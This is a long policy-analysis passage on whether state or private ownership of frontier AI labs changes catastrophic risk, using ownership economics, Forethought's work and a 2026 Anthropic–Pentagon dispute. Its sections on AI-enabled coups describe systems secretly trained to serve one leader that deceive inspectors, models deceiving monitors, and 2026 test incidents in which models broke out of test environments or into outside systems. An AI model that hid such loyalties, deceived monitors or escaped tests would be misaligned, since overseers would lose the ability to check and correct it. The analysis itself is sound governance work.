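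Corruption and patronage could both affect AI labs. A corrupt politician might sell a state lab too cheaply. A frontier lab has too few employees for its jobs to win many votes, but a national project could put its data centres in the districts of helpful legislators. Patronage might make a state lab safer if the surplus staff worked on testing.

### An owner who can turn the asset on the public

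In both cases, the politician's selfishness costs the public money. The corrupt politician gives the prison to the wrong owner, but an honest official still deals with that owner afterwards. The one who hands out jobs as patronage pays too many people to do an ordinary job. Neither wants to use the prison against the public. Rulers have used prisons that way, but they needed police, judges and guards to cooperate.

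Hart and colleagues come closest to this problem in their example of a treacherous general, whom the government can dismiss on suspicion. The danger there comes from someone below the government. If the danger is the person at the top, nobody has the same power to dismiss him, and public ownership gives the veto to the person who would gain from misuse.

A simple extension of the model shows how much a private owner's veto is worth. Suppose an official could use a lab's AI to monitor his political opponents, which would be worth 10 to him and cost the public 100. Let a be the value he puts on a dollar of public loss, relative to a dollar of his own. Hart and colleagues assume that a is 1, so he would not do it. If the state owns the lab, he goes ahead when 10 is more than 100a. If the lab is private, he must also persuade its owner, who will want a payment K for the damage to the owner's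 conscience, reputation and staff loyalty. The official pays with public money, so he goes ahead when 10 is more than a(100 + K).

| Who owns the lab | Payment the owner wants | The official goes ahead if he values a dollar of public loss at less than |
|---|---|---|
| State | None | 10 cents |
| Private | 10 | 9 cents |
| Private | 100 | 5 cents |
| Private | 900 | 1 cent |
| Private | No payment is enough | Never |

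A private owner who would cooperate for a modest payment offers little protection against an official who doesn't care about the public, because the official will readily spend public money. The protection is strong only if the owner would refuse almost any sum. The official can also use threats. An owner who wanted 100 will accept 10 if the official can otherwise take away business worth 90. If there are several labs, the official needs to persuade only the most willing one. If the official is benevolent, the owner's power to refuse has no benefit, and the owner may use it to charge the public for cooperating.

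This example leaves out the possibility that the private owner will misuse the lab himself.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over this kind of veto. Anthropic signed a contract with the Department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the contract prohibited using Anthropic's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Department asked AI companies for unrestricted access to their models, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon*. It wanted contracts to allow "all lawful use", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

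*Anthropic vs. the Pentagon* (Bellan, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that a vendor's rules should not limit the Department. The Department also worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government offered as evidence that Anthropic's model, Claude, had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms of use. On this view, an elected government, not a company, should decide how to fight within the law.

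The case for Anthropic's limits is that the law may not be enough. The think tank CEPA explains that surveillance agencies have had to set priorities because they have few linguists and analysts. AI removes much of that constraint, so a government could watch far more people without a change in the law. A contract that allows every lawful use therefore permits more surveillance as AI becomes more capable. The Department's wish for such a contract is not evidence that it planned either of the uses Anthropic had ruled out.

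Privacy International's *The Anthropic and US Government conflict is larger than you think* describes how officials considered putting pressure on Anthropic by ending the business relationship, designating the company a "supply chain risk", or using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Fortune says this was the first time the Department had applied that label to an American-led company. Amodei replied that the action was not legally sound and would not affect the vast majority of Anthropic's customers.

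Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. In August, a federal court in California found that the designation under one statute was invalid and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the other covers "any person". The majority in Washington found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The dissenting judge thought that this statute also required malicious intent. Anthropic had challenged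 the ruling by mid-November.

Each side can find support in Hart and colleagues. The Department's fear resembles their example of a company that withholds weapons in an emergency. But that company does so to extract money, whereas Anthropic gave up business by refusing. The Department also had other suppliers. Wikipedia's *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute* describes OpenAI as hurrying to reach a deal without the constraints that Anthropic had sought. If that is right, Anthropic's veto protected the public only from misuse of Claude. If four capable labs each had an independent 30% chance of agreeing to a request, the chance that at least one would agree is 76%.

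The appeals court's ruling makes it riskier for a company to insist on such a veto. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, the ruling may let the government exclude domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The case would not have arisen at a state lab, because the official could have given the order, and any resistance would have had to come from staff, courts or legislators.

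### One project and the seizure of power

The most serious misuse would be an attempt to take over the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, argues that AI could make this much easier. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems replaced enough of those people, a leader would need far less cooperation. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Some of the scenarios also require armies to use fully autonomous weapons widely.

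Forethought describes several ways it could happen. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI systems obey him, and the systems might follow an illegal order if nobody had settled whether his orders or the law took priority. The head of an AI project could secretly train a system to serve him, then have it train its successors to do the same. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to find weaknesses in military software or the constitution.

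These risks are also difficult to observe. Even a leader may not know whether they would seize power, since Forethought thinks that many people would try only if they happened to get the opportunity. If a secretly loyal system is good enough at deception, an inspector would find nothing wrong with it.

A single project would make inspection harder. Labs that are about equally capable can use their systems to check each other's. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it has the expertise to test its systems, and it cannot rely on its own AI to do so because that AI may be part of the problem. It also has no competitors pushing it to sell its best systems, so fewer outsiders have comparable ones. If the army and government get all their AI from that project, a single hidden flaw or loyalty would affect every system they use.

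*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) compares one project with several. A single project would work closely with the government because it would not have to share the president's attention with other projects. Its designers could add checks, such as letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But a government could abandon that policy, whereas a company with rivals must keep selling to survive. The researchers conclude that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but they stress how uncertain they are. They say they could be wrong if, for example, only a central project could protect its models from theft, or if regulation failed to restrain racing between private labs. They also did not model how the risk of a coup compares with that of losing control of AI, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned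 AI below 10%, lower than many people do.

This is an argument against having a single project, not against state ownership. As Hart and colleagues point out, a government can own several competing firms, and a private firm can be a monopoly. But advocates of a national effort often expect a merger. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading labs will "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), with the government in charge.

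*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that participants in a forecasting workshop estimated a 34% chance (90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%) that a project led by the US government would be the first to build AI at a very advanced level. If that happened, they estimated a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control the project. Together, these estimates imply about a one in six chance that a project under military or intelligence control would be first.

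### Why some people still prefer a government project

A company's chief executive could also seize power. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the people most likely to insert secret loyalties into AI systems, because they control how the systems are built and may replace their researchers with obedient AI. In one of its scenarios, a company automates its own research and builds factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive has the robots make an army of small drones and takes over the capital.

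Companies have weak defences against their own leaders. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the board's formal right to remove him was not enough to keep him out.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by a Forethought researcher, considers what would happen if AI progress suddenly became so fast that the first project to build AGI could dominate every other power. It argues that a company would be the least likely kind of project to get that far, because its government has much more military force, can monitor it and can take it over. The government would therefore probably end up in charge anyway, after a hurried takeover, so the note favours a government-led project from the start. It adds that corporate governance was not designed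 to control political power and is untested at it, while democratic government is the best method that people have tried. A company's AI would by default obey its chief executive or its largest shareholders, who represent a small part of society.

The note recommends that several democracies run the project together, so that if one government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It also recommends that the members renegotiate after a fixed period. The note is described as unfinished work, and it argues only that the danger of an accidental world government makes these features more attractive, not that they are best overall. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also tentatively favors an international project, but the concentration of power remains one of its main hesitations.

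So the disagreement is mostly about who would be left to stop a leader who misused the systems.

| Arrangement | Who might misuse the systems | Who could stop him |
|---|---|---|
| Several private labs | A chief executive, or an official who finds a willing lab | The government, rival labs, a board |
| One state project | The head of the project or of the government | Courts, legislators, voters, soldiers who refuse orders |
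| One project shared by democracies | The same people, if other members allow it | The same people, and the other governments |

Governments can restrain companies by force, but nobody has comparable force to use against a government. This favours private labs as long as the government is stronger than they are. If a lab's systems became powerful enough to overcome the state, that advantage would disappear, and the lab's chief executive would face fewer legal and political checks than a president does.

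Forethought's practical recommendation falls between the two. It is to avoid a single project unless other dangers require one, to prefer partnerships to nationalisation, and to write contracts that let both the company and the government veto especially dangerous projects. Anthropic's experience shows that the government may refuse to sign such a contract and can punish the company for insisting.

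### Risks that outlast a term of office

An honest official may also neglect the risk of a disaster that will probably not happen until he has left office. If the chance of disaster is 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4% over a president's four-year term and 26% over thirty years.

Suppose a shortcut saves a lab 10 now but adds a 1% yearly risk of a disaster that would cost the public 100. The official approves if the saving is greater than the harm he expects in the years he counts.

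| Years the official counts | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (one term) | 3.9% | 3.9 | Approve |
| 8 (two terms) | 7.7% | 7.7 | Approve |
| 30 | 26% | 26 | Refuse |

The official would refuse only if he looked at least ten and a half years ahead. The standard model avoids this problem because Hart and colleagues assume no discounting, so the official cares as much about later harm as about immediate savings. They do not consider an official who leaves office before the harm occurs.

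The problem is much less serious when voters can see the risk. If they knew the shortcut had added a 1% risk each year, they could punish the official at the next election for all thirty years of danger. When nobody can see the risk, he gets credit for the saving, and any disaster would probably happen under a successor.

Company executives have no fixed term. Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 and Amodei has run Anthropic since he helped found it in 2021, so both have already served longer than a single presidential term. A founder might also want the company to outlive him. Executives have another reason to look ahead because they can sell their shares. Suppose the disaster would also cost shareholders 100, and an executive plans to sell all his shares in four years. If investors can see the risk, they will pay less for those shares because they expect losses long after he has gone. This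 gives him a reason to refuse the shortcut, even though he will not be there for most of the danger. A politician does not have this reason because he cannot sell his office.

If investors cannot see the risk, the share price rises by the saving of 10 and the executive approves. Private ownership therefore loses its advantage in the same circumstances in which voters lose control over the official. Even if investors see the risk, they count only their own losses, not the public's. In an industry where the leading firms are a few months apart, an executive who fears losing to a rival may look no further ahead than a politician before an election.

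Career officials who stay for decades might get a state lab to account for risks further in the future than its ministers would. A ruler who expected to stay in power for thirty years would also take most of the risk into account. But a ruler who does not have to face voters has less reason to care about harm to anyone except himself.

### A state that hid an accident

Soviet leaders did not face competitive elections, and in 1979 they concealed a deadly accident at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) that produced anthrax spores. People usually catch anthrax through the skin from infected animals. The inhaled form is rare and very often fatal. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, someone removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it, and the machines ran for several hours without it. Spores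 drifted to a ceramics factory and beyond.

The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The exact number of deaths is unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths between 4 April and 18 May 1979, while witnesses put the deaths at about 105. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* gives 77 confirmed inhalational cases and 68 deaths in 43 days, from a release that may have been as small as several milligrams.

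They had a strong reason to lie, because admitting where the anthrax came from would have meant admitting a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty prohibited developing and producing such weapons, and it had come into force on 26 March 1975, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* records. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had been responsible. He had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the accident.

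In Schmidt's theory, ownership gives the state inside information. It probably did here, but the state kept that information from the public. A private company might also have lied about the filter, but it could not have sent the secret police to collect hospital records or dictated what the newspapers printed. When the state owns the laboratory and also controls the hospitals, the police and the press, nobody independent is left to discover the harm.

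The Challenger accident also happened under state ownership, but a presidential commission published its findings within five months, including Feynman's criticism of NASA's managers. Compound 19 was a secret weapons plant in a dictatorship, while Challenger exploded on live television in a democracy. Despite these differences, the two cases suggest that the public is safer if independent people can investigate the state owner. A civilian AI project with an active legislature and press would be closer to NASA, and a secret project under military or intelligence control would be closer to Compound 19, even in a democracy.

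Arms control could create the same motive with AI. If governments agreed to limit the training of advanced models, a state lab that had an accident while breaking the agreement would have the same reason to hide it as the Soviet Union did. A private lab would have a similar reason, but its government might be willing to reveal the accident.

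## Does unmeasurable risk make ownership irrelevant?

Who owns the labs may still matter even if no owner can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe or pay for the damage. Economists have proved that ownership makes no difference under certain conditions, but labs face nearly the opposite conditions.

### When ownership provably makes no difference

Schmidt takes half of the proof from Oliver Williamson's idea of selective intervention. A government that takes over a firm can leave it as it was, with the same managers on the same incentive pay, and step in only when it can improve on what the private owner would have done. A state firm should therefore never do worse than a private one.

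In 1987 David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz argued the converse, that a private firm should never do worse than a state one. They proposed that the government auction the right to run the firm and promise to pay the winner exactly what the output is worth to society. Suppose a service is worth 100 to the public and costs 60 to provide. Competing bidders will offer up to 40 for the contract, so the public pays 60 overall, and the government never needs to learn the firm's costs. The winner also makes the right decisions afterwards. It rejects a shortcut that saves 5 but does 8 of harm, because its payment would fall by 8, and adopts an improvement that costs 6 and is worth 10, because its payment rises by 10.

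Schmidt calls the combined result an "irrelevance proposition". It holds even if the government is not benevolent. For example, a government that wanted to create pointless jobs could either order a state firm to hire people or pay a private firm to hire them.

The proposition requires that the two sides can pay each other any amount and can write a contract that covers the firm's whole life, with a price for everything it might produce in every situation. Schmidt thinks people overlook these two requirements. The auction also needs several bidders who do not collude and who hold similar beliefs about the business.

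In principle, a government could apply this scheme to an AI lab without measuring the risk. It would pay the lab what its models were worth and charge it for any disaster, and the owner would have to estimate how likely a disaster was. No owner could pay a $5 trillion charge, which is one reason the scheme fails. But suppose somebody could, and the lab's next model is worth $50 billion. A bidder who puts the chance of disaster at 0.1% expects to pay $5 billion in charges and will bid up to $45 billion. A bidder who puts it at 2% expects to pay $100 billion and will not bid. When nobody can measure the risk, the bidder with the lowest estimate of it wins the lab. Ordinary markets may have a similar tendency, although some people have other reasons to run a lab. Amodei, for example, runs one even though his estimates of the danger are high.

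Ownership is irrelevant in these proofs because the contract has already settled every decision. The owner of an AI lab still has many decisions to make, so anyone who thinks ownership is irrelevant to AI risk must claim that all owners have equal ability and equal reason to decide well.

### The argument for AI labs

The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Ownership affects safety only through what the owner learns about the risk and what he must pay if there is a disaster.
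2. No owner learns the risk.
3. No owner can pay for the harm.

Therefore, ownership makes no difference to safety.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The payment premise is true, since nobody could cover a $5 trillion disaster, let alone extinction. But owners who cannot pay in full may still behave differently from one another. A private owner with $1.5 trillion to lose will buy tests that an owner with $20 billion will not. An official who cares about the victims counts their losses whether or not he could compensate them. Besley and Ghatak (2001), in *Government versus private ownership of public goods*, base ownership on how much each party values the benefits, and a person can value something without being able to pay for its loss.

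Owners often know whether a change makes a lab safer, even though no owner learns the size of the risk or how much the change reduces it. They learn, for example, which models broke out of their test environments. They can also see that repairing a failed automatic shutdown makes a lab safer without knowing the probability of catastrophe. The effect of other changes is less obvious. Publishing what a lab knows about a dangerous capability may help other developers to avoid that capability or to build it.

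Ownership can also matter because it affects how much a government knows about a firm. Schmidt describes a model by Carl Shapiro and Robert Willig in which the official who oversees a firm may have his own aims. Selling the firm leaves him knowing less about it, which makes it harder for him to pursue those aims. A government could have the same reason not to own an AI lab, because an official who knew less about the lab's systems would find it harder to misuse them.

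These objections weaken the argument but do not defeat it. Someone could still say that every owner is in the same position when facing a danger that no test can detect and that would leave no survivors. The bigger problem is the premise that ownership affects safety only through what owners learn and what they pay. Owners also differ in ways that do not depend on anyone measuring the risk.

### Weaker rewards for visible results

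How strongly an owner rewards what he can see affects the harm he cannot see. In the earlier example of hidden harm, the state lab did half as much damage as the private one for this reason alone.

Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian (2004), in *Incentives in Markets, Firms and Governments*, give a reason to expect this difference to last. In their model, strong incentives lead people to put effort into looking productive. Weaker incentives would be better for everyone, but markets cannot commit to them because employers compete. Governments may be able to, even under self-interested politicians. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest this is because government operation makes it harder to compare producers, and such comparisons strengthen incentives. Investors in five competing labs can see every month which lab's model scored highest. A minister with a single national lab has less to compare it with, though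 he could still compare it with foreign labs.

This is only a tendency among governments, and a race could reverse it. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017), a study of China's "death ceiling" programme, is a reason not to assume that state officials respond only weakly to targets. An official whose career depends on the number of deaths he reports has a reason to report fewer, whether or not fewer people die.

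In an influential economic theory of nonprofits, an organisation's form matters because people cannot check what it does, which comes close to reversing the irrelevance argument. Choi (2014), in *Relational Sanctions against Non-Profit Organizations*, describes the theory as treating nonprofit status as a way of committing to good quality when quality is hard or impossible to verify. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, show why even a selfish founder might choose it. By limiting what he can take out of the firm, he reassures customers, staff and donors that he has less reason to exploit them later.

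Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extends the model to repeated dealings and finds that for-profit status is preferable when firms can sustain a reputation. A lab can build a reputation for models that write good code, but not easily for avoiding catastrophes, because a reckless lab will probably have the same clean record as a careful one for many years. This favours weaker profit incentives. But the founder in Glaeser and Shleifer's model accepts them because he gains from his customers' trust, and few customers would pay more for protection that mostly benefits strangers. Someone else, most obviously the state, would have to insist on weaker incentives.

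The state can weaken a manager's incentives without owning the lab. Schmidt describes a model by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole in which the manager of a regulated private firm responds to separate incentive schemes from the regulator and the shareholders, and makes less effort than he would if he dealt with the government alone. A closely regulated private lab might therefore put less effort into finding shortcuts, but it might also do less safety research.

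Hart compares two ways of paying private companies to build and run a prison. If one company does both, it gains from design choices that make the prison cheaper to run. It might install an electric fence, which saves on guards but may not be what the government wanted. If the government pays one company to build the prison and another to run it, the builder gains nothing from the fence and does not install it. Both arrangements use private companies, and neither requires anyone to measure the harm the fence does.

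An AI lab could make a similar choice during training by picking a design that makes a model cheaper to run but harder for people to monitor. A company that trained models for a fixed fee and never sold them would have no reason to choose that design. It would also have no reason to add safety features the contract did not mention, just as Hart's builder puts up the cheapest prison that meets the specification. Separating building from operating works best when the government can describe the building well in a contract, but nobody can yet describe a safe model that well.

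Such arrangements change incentives without changing ownership. *State Versus Private Ownership* argues that governments can address many social concerns about private firms through contracts and regulation, and recommends private ownership where the incentives to innovate and contain costs must be strong. But when a lab can take hidden shortcuts, weak incentives of this kind may be better.

### Who has to prove what

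When there is no evidence either way about the risk, the result depends on what happens if officials do nothing. In that case, a private lab can release its model, but a state lab must wait.

Regulation can change the default for a private lab. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes first requiring developers to notify the government of large training runs, and later requiring them to assess the risks and perhaps obtain approval in advance, as they would for a rocket launch or some biological experiments. If regulators could not be assured that the risk was low enough, the run would not go ahead. A regulator can apply this default only to actions defined in a rule, such as training runs above a certain size, whereas a state owner can also veto decisions that no rule covers.

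A state owner may have a veto, but an official must use it. The state owned the space shuttle, and NASA had the right to refuse any launch until somebody showed that it was safe. Yet on the night before the Challenger accident, the default was to launch unless somebody showed that it was unsafe. Robert Lund, the head of engineering at Morton Thiokol, told the presidential commission that his side had found itself trying to prove that the boosters would not work, and could not.

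A strict default that requires labs to prove their risk is low becomes a ban if nobody can measure the risk. An official who did not want a ban would have to accept weaker evidence, such as a list of completed tests, and the lab would then have a reason to complete the list as cheaply as possible. The evidence the official accepted would then matter more than who owned the lab.

### Speed and computing power

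An owner who cannot tell how dangerous a model is can still measure the computing power used to train it. Regulators already use computing power as a proxy for danger, because they often learn what a model can do only after training. The same proposal for four institutions points out that frontier training needs large, expensive data centres and chips that very few companies make, and suggests that governments let companies accumulate those chips only if they accept oversight. Auditors could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run.

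A state owner could act more directly by ordering its lab to use fewer chips or to wait. If slower progress gives researchers more time to find faults, the order makes the lab safer without revealing how dangerous it was. The order might also let a rival take the lead, so its effect on global risk depends on who the rival is.

Forethought examines this question for a single Western project but cannot settle it. If the leading American lab is three months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of the closest Chinese lab, it can wait three months before another lab catches up. If the government merged the American labs, the merged project could wait nine months, and pooling their computing power might lengthen the lead.

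Several things could cancel this gain. China might merge its own labs in response, try harder to steal the project's models, or act to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The project might become bureaucratic and lose its lead. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause when the lead was supposed to give them time to do so. Forethought also notes that teams within a single project can race each other, and that competition between labs can improve safety if they examine each other's systems or try to look more responsible than their rivals.

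The arguments for and against combining AI labs can be closely balanced, as they are for model theft. Merging five labs into one project would leave one security system that might fail instead of five, and the project could call on the government's best protection. But spies would have more reason to attack it, and might start sooner. A large enough project could also employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate labs would have, giving an attacker more ways in.

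### The number of labs

If five labs each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. With a single lab, it is 1%.

| Risk at each lab | Risk with one lab | Risk with five independent labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |

Five independent labs are together riskier than one lab of the same kind whenever each lab's risk is above 0% and below 100%, so an official who doesn't know the risk can still rank the two arrangements. If the owner controls how many labs there are, this is the clearest counterexample to the claim that ownership can affect safety only through what owners learn and pay.

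The ranking is certain to hold only if the single project is no more dangerous than each lab was. If each of the five labs had a 1% risk, the project would still be safer than all five together as long as its own risk stayed below 4.9%. Its risk might rise because nobody outside the project could check its systems, or because it combined everyone's computing power to build more capable models. Its risk might fall because it had no domestic rivals pressuring it to rush and could put the best safety researchers from all five labs on one team.

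If five labs would each do one dangerous training run and a merged project does all five, the project has the same 4.9% risk as the separate labs. Merging reduces the risk only if it reduces the number of dangerous activities, for example by replacing five similar runs with one.

The labs might also fail for the same reason. Researchers move between them and use similar training methods, so if a model learned to deceive its monitors in one lab, models in the others might well do the same. The next table keeps each lab's risk at 1% but assumes some of it comes from a single cause that would affect all five labs at once.

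| Share of each lab's risk that comes from the common cause | Risk with five labs |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Half | 3.0% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.4% |
| All | 1.0% |

The last column also shows the risk level that a single project must stay below to be safer than the separate labs. If the labs share every cause of failure, merging them would not reduce the risk, and a merged project even slightly more careless than the labs would increase it. The 2026 incidents suggest the labs share at least some causes, since models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all broke into outside systems during tests. But those failures were small, and a catastrophe might have quite different causes.

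Several labs could also protect people from one another's accidents. If the other four could contain half of the catastrophes that any one lab would otherwise cause, the risk with five independent labs would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. A single project would have no equally capable lab to help contain its accidents.

Labs are unlikely to be equally dangerous either. Suppose that four have a risk of 0.5% and the fifth has a risk of 5%. The total is 6.9%, most of which comes from the fifth. Closing only that lab brings the total down to 2.0%. A merger that gave the single project the average risk of the five, 1.4%, would be a little better, but one that put the fifth lab's managers in charge would leave the risk at 5%. A government that could tell which lab was careless might not need to own any of them.

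No single government can merge every lab in the world. Suppose that three of the five labs are American and two are foreign, and each has a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe. Merging the American labs leaves three developers and reduces the total risk from 4.9% to 3.0%. If the foreign labs responded by rushing and their risk doubled to 2% each, the total would return to 4.9%.

Hart and colleagues point out that the number of labs is a separate question from who owns them. A government could buy five labs and keep them apart, but it could also order them to merge. Private labs that wanted to merge would need their shareholders' consent and might face objections under competition law. State ownership therefore lets the government choose how many labs there are, and most advocates of a national project want only one.

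### Two labs that differ only in their owner

Two hypothetical labs have the same researchers, software, computers and budget, but the state owns one and private shareholders own the other. Neither has any safety data, such as test results, incident records or logs that anybody can interpret.

A private lab and a state lab start out doing the same work. In the second week, a researcher at each lab thinks of a training method that would finish the next model a month early, but nobody can say whether it is dangerous. The private lab's chief executive expects the extra month to bring in revenue, so he adopts the method immediately. The state lab's director must ask an official. If the official approves any method without evidence of danger, the state lab adopts it a little later. If he requires evidence of safety, the state lab never adopts it. Over a year, the private lab's researchers may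 also propose more such methods, because their lab rewards them better for saving time.

The private lab sells its finished model to as many customers as it can. The state lab has no sales target, and its owner may give the model to government agencies first. Wide release gives criminals more chances to misuse the model but also gives more people a chance to notice faults. Restricted release means fewer people can misuse the model or notice faults, and it raises the danger that the state itself will misuse it. Without data, nobody can say which release is safer, but their risks are different.

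Then a researcher at each lab asks for $50 million to find a way of measuring the danger. The state owner has more reason to pay if he is willing to act on the answer. If only he pays and the research succeeds, his lab will eventually have safety data and the other will not. Owners can therefore affect how much their labs learn about the danger, even if both labs start out knowing equally little.

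| Decision | What differs between the owners | Which lab is safer |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt a faster training method | Who must approve it, and who profits | The state lab, if its official is cautious and is not in a race |
| Release the model | Whether money comes from customers | Unclear |
| Pay for research into the danger | Who bears the harm, and who fears the findings | The state lab, if its owner would act on them |

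The state lab would behave like the private one if its researchers got the same bonuses, its director had a sales target and could adopt new methods without asking, and the official cared only about profit. But it would then be a private lab whose shares the government happens to hold. Unlike the owner in Williamson's selective intervention, who steps in only when doing so would help, the government would never step in. Governments seldom take over a company without intending to change how it is run.

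Some of the 2026 ownership proposals come close to being irrelevant to safety. A 5% government stake in OpenAI would probably make little difference because it would not change who controls the company. That would be true even if everyone knew the risk exactly.

### No difference, or a difference nobody can sign

The irrelevance argument seems stronger than it is because people confuse the claim that state ownership would leave the risk unchanged with the claim that it would change the risk in an unknown direction.

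Suppose the chance of a catastrophe under private ownership is 2%. If ownership makes no difference, the chance is also 2% under state ownership. If ownership matters but the direction of its effect is unknown, the chance under state ownership might be 1% or 3%, with equal odds. The average is 2% in both cases, so an official who has to choose today and cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either owner.

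The difference between saying that ownership has no effect on risk and saying that its effect is unknown matters if a decision-maker can learn more before choosing an owner. Suppose state ownership is equally likely to raise or lower the risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point, which changes the expected loss by $50 billion. Half the time, the decision-maker would learn that state ownership was safer, change the owner and save that amount, so the information is worth $25 billion on average. If ownership has no effect, the information is worth nothing. An unknown effect should also make the decision-maker more reluctant to make a change that can't be reversed.

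The fact that nobody can measure the risk means at most that we cannot tell which owner is safer, not that the owners are equally safe. To conclude that they are, we would have to show that they would make the same decisions, and the two imaginary labs do not. We do know the direction of some effects. Weaker rewards for visible savings reduce hidden shortcuts, and fewer independent labs of the same kind mean fewer chances of an accident. But nobody knows the overall effect on risk once the government is in a race or misuses the systems itself.

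People who think the distinction is useless for policy have a good reply. A senator voting on a bill to nationalise the labs can only vote yes or no. The $25 billion is available only if a study can show which owner is safer, and no study can do that if nobody can measure the risk under either owner. A catastrophe might reveal something, but too late to be useful. The senator should therefore treat an unknown difference the same as no difference, and decide on other grounds, such as cost, political freedom and who receives the profits. Even the researchers who think the difference could be large seem to end up near this position. Forethought calls the effect of centralising "very unclear", says readers shouldn't be confident that it would be good, and recommends work that would help whether there were one project or several.

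Much of this is right as advice for a single vote. An unknown effect on safety cannot decide the question, and both sides of the ownership debate would do better to admit it. But the reply wrongly assumes that a useful study must measure the chance of a catastrophe. A study could instead measure the things that make one owner safer than another, such as how much of a visible gain managers keep in state and private labs, how often officials refuse requests that come without evidence, how quickly each kind of lab detects a fault that an inspector has planted, and how often different labs fail for the same reason. Each of these could change a reasonable person's view of which lab is safer, even though none gives a probability of catastrophe.

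The answers would also affect how a government wrote its bill. Forethought also recommends designing governance structures that avoid the worst features of one project or of several, which makes sense only if those features affect the outcome. A senator who believed that ownership made no difference would have no safety reason to care whether a state lab paid bonuses for speed or needed approval to skip a test, but one who believed that the direction of its effect was unknown would care a great deal, because those clauses might determine the direction.

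The sceptic still has a point about timing. Comparing state and private labs would take years and can't begin until a state lab exists. Meanwhile the present owners keep control, and in an industry that trains several new models a year, the most dangerous decisions may come before any results.
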